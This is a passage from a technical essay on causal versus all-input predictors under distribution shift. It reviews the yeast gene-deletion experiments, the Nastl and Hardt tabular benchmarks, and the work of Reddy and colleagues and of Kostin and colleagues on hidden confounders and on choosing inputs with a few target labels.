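A predictor built only on causes can also do better on average, not just in the worst case, if the relation between the label and its effects varies enough between populations. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which the label has causes X and one effect, Z = γY + noise, and the slope γ differs between populations. If the slopes average zero, a regression on all inputs, fitted to the pooled sources, is never better on average than one on the causes alone. But an average of zero means the effect is as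 likely to fall as to rise with the label, which would be strange for a symptom. If the average is not zero, the regression on causes alone does better only when the slopes vary enough.

A simple example shows how much an effect's dependence on the label must vary before a causal predictor does better on average. Let the severity of a disease be Y = X + noise and a symptom be Z = γY + noise, where X and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. If γ is 1 in the source, the best source predictor is (X + Z)/2, with a squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor, which uses X alone, has an error of 1 for any γ. If γ halves in the target, the error of the source predictor rises to 0.875, which is still lower. Over many targets where γ has mean 1 and variance V, its average error is (1 + V)/2, so the causal predictor is better on average only if V exceeds 1. If γ is normally distributed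 with V = 1, the symptom decreases as the disease gets worse in about one target in six.

Deliberate interventions can produce shifts of this size. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in yeast from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. They predicted one gene's activity from that of ten others, in a held-out sample where one of those ten had been deleted. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the label, and ordinary regression on the pooled data worked well, as expected. In 269 problems the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the label but did not cause it. Ordinary regression did badly on these, and predictors built on stable subsets made fewer severe errors.

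The experiment shows that the method can help on real data when someone intervenes directly on an input, but not how often it helps, because the researchers chose the 269 problems partly for their difficulty. On another data set, called School, the method did only as well as pooling, perhaps because the populations differed too little.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a model of lung cancer risk is applied to a clinical trial after being developed in an observational study, and the correlations among its inputs change. A model without causal constraints had lower error than a causally constrained one in the study, but higher error in the trial. This is another case where the causal model transfers better, but the example was constructed to illustrate that point.

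### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the claim on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government institutions and a doctor to sort the inputs of each task into nested groups:

- Causal: the input almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the input.
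- Arguably causal: the causal inputs, plus those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- All: every recorded input.

In the task of predicting who has a diabetes diagnosis, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group added obesity, diet, exercise and others. Diet was only arguably causal because diabetes can lead people to change what they eat. Six more inputs, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

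In all 16 tasks, predictors with all inputs were at least as accurate as predictors with only causal inputs, in both the source and the target. Their accuracy also fell no more from source to target than that of the causal predictors, so the causal predictors did not transfer better in either sense. Predictors with the arguably causal inputs did better than those with only the causal ones. Where a task had recorded effects of the label, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the target. These conclusions did not change when Nastl and Hardt moved single inputs between groups.

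Algorithms designed to find stable relations did not help either. Invariant causal prediction and another causal discovery method either failed to run or selected inputs that did no better than the arguably causal group. Invariant risk minimisation, which searches for features that give the same best classifier in every source population, usually performed within the range of ordinary models trained on the causal and arguably causal inputs.

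This is the strongest evidence against the practical claim that a predictor should use only causes. Nastl and Hardt say it does not contradict the theorems, because they think typical tabular data are unlikely to meet the theorems' assumptions. They conclude that anyone who recommends causal methods should produce real benchmark data on which those methods succeed. The yeast data partly meet that demand, but deleting genes in a laboratory is very different from moving a predictor to another state or hospital.

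### Missing causes and mild shifts

The theorem requires the label's conditional distribution given the chosen inputs to stay fixed, which a strict list of causes may not ensure. In the data for predicting deaths in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt counted five of the 7,491 inputs as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. If those five omit many real causes, the conditional distribution can change, as in the boiler example. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude relevant causes.

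Results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot. They used the same groups of inputs on eight of the tasks. The table shows average accuracy in the target.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO, which reduces the error in the worst source population | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
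| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| V-REx, which penalises differences in error between source populations | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

With XGBoost, adding the plausible causes to the certain ones raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all other inputs raised it by another 0.28. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal inputs did better than all inputs. These results are averages over a few randomly chosen settings of each method, so the small differences may be noise. The large gain came from adding plausible causes, so it gives little reason to think that inputs with no plausible effect on the label are important for transfer.

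The benchmark also provides little evidence about effects of the label, because Nastl and Hardt classified inputs as effects in only five of the 16 tasks. It mostly compares a few causes with many other inputs, rather than with effects.

Another reply is that the shifts were too mild for predictors built on causes to do better. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). In 11 of the 14, a well-tuned standard model lost less than 7 points of accuracy between source and target, and on the income task it lost only 1.25. Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations, in which causal inputs gave the best target accuracy only after a strong shift.

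Mild shifts can't fully explain this result, because the causal predictors also did no better on the three of the 14 tasks with large losses: 11 points for college completion, 14 for public health insurance and 34 for whether a student answers the next question correctly. But a large loss doesn't necessarily mean that the shift was the kind that gives causal predictors an advantage, in which the label's effects become misleading while the mechanism that produces the label stays the same.

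Some of the tasks separate source from target by a probable cause of the label, which makes a change in the label's mechanism likely. Gardner and colleagues split by body mass index when predicting high blood pressure, by education when predicting unemployment, and by poverty when predicting lead in children's blood. In causal graphs of these tasks, D has an arrow into the label or into an unrecorded cause of it. The source also contains nobody from the target's category, so even if body mass index were recorded, a model could not learn from the source how high blood pressure depends on it in the target. The worst-case theorem does not cover this situation.

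*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) makes a similar criticism. Several inputs classified as causal had unstable relations with the label, while some non-causal inputs had stable ones. According to the paper, because Nastl and Hardt did not check stability before choosing the inputs, their results show that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail, but not whether causal predictors generalise better when those assumptions hold.

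That is right about the theorem, but it does less to defend the practical advice. An analyst needs labels from the target to check which inputs are stable there, and with those labels could choose inputs by their stability or accuracy without asking whether they were causes. Without labels, the analyst has only the belief that causes tend to be stable, which these tasks give little reason to rely on.

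### Hidden common causes as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between populations. For example, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Other inputs can then improve predictions by standing in for the hidden variable, as limescale did for hard water.

Their main evidence from real data is that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differed between populations in each of the eight tasks. A hidden common cause would produce this pattern, but so would separate changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) with no hidden common cause at all. As an invented example, suppose that one state has more poor households than another and also a more generous benefit:

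| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Households that are poor | 20% | 40% |
| Poor households that get the benefit | 50% | 80% |
| Other households that get the benefit | 5% | 5% |
| All households that get the benefit | 14% | 35% |
| Recipients who are poor | 71% | 91% |

The two states chose their rules without regard to how many people were poor, and nothing unrecorded influences both a household's income and its eligibility within either state. All four distributions still differ, so this pattern cannot distinguish hidden common causes from ordinary changes in the inputs and the mechanism. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden common causes for several data sets. Its suggestions are plausible hypotheses, but they are not evidence that those causes exist.

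The reported sizes of the shifts have a separate problem. Reddy and colleagues measure each shift by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the conditional, they report values between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight tasks. But every label in TableShift is a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most 1 bit of information, so no other variable can provide 2 bits about it. Their other three measurements imply a value for the conditional, because, writing I for mutual information,

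I(Y; D | X) = I(Y; D) + I(X; D | Y) − I(X; D).

This gives values from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public insurance. The conditional distribution probably changed in these tasks, but much less than the reported figures suggest.

Reddy and colleagues also offer a proof that, with a hidden common cause, good predictions require learning relations specific to each population. The proof uses two inequalities for the case where the features cause the label:

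I(features; D | Y) ≥ I(features; D)

I(Y; D) ≥ I(Y; D | features)

With the features in place of X, the identity above implies that the left side minus the right side of the first inequality equals the right side minus the left side of the second. Both inequalities can therefore hold only if both are equalities, so the proof covers only this special case and does not establish the general claim. Hidden common causes are still a reasonable and probably common explanation, but this evidence does not show that they are the main reason predictors using all inputs did better.

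### Choosing inputs with a few target labels

A few labels from the target population can help an analyst choose between a stable predictor and a more informative one. Kostin and colleagues analyse this choice for linear regression. They suggest two reasons why ordinary models often beat causal methods on realistic data: analysts cannot tell from the source populations which inputs are stable, and stable inputs may predict the label poorly in a particular target population.

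Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom appears. The analyst doesn't know whether the other symptom changes too, so the candidate input sets are the causes alone and the causes plus that second symptom. Including the second symptom improves predictions if it is stable, but may worsen them if it isn't. The analyst trains a predictor on each set using the plentiful source data, then uses the target labels to choose between the two predictors or combine them.

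Whether this works depends on the margin, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. Kostin and colleagues prove that the analyst can exploit the best candidate if the margin is at least of the order of

log(number of candidates) / number of labelled target records.

The result also requires enough source data and a limit on how much the inputs shift. Ignoring constants, two candidates with a margin of 0.01 require about 100 target labels. Simple cross-validation may need about 10,000, because the number of labels it needs can grow with the square of 1/margin. The more efficient method repeatedly narrows down the candidates and combines those that remain.

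An analyst using only target data needs on the order of d/ε labels to get within ε of the best linear predictor, where d is the number of inputs. If the margin is large enough and the source provides a good candidate, on the order of d labels can be enough. With 50 inputs and an ε of 0.01, that is roughly 50 labels instead of 5,000, ignoring constants.

They also prove that if the margin is too small for the number of target labels, no method can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data. In that case, knowing the causal graph may not improve on learning without it. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the populations differ a lot. This agrees with the yeast experiment and with the simulations by Nastl and Hardt.

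Labelled target data can also show that the unstable input is the better predictor. In the earlier example where the effect's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the effect would give the right answer in about 40 of 50 labelled target cases, and the cause in about 30. An analyst who kept only inputs with a fixed conditional would have discarded the better predictor before seeing those cases.
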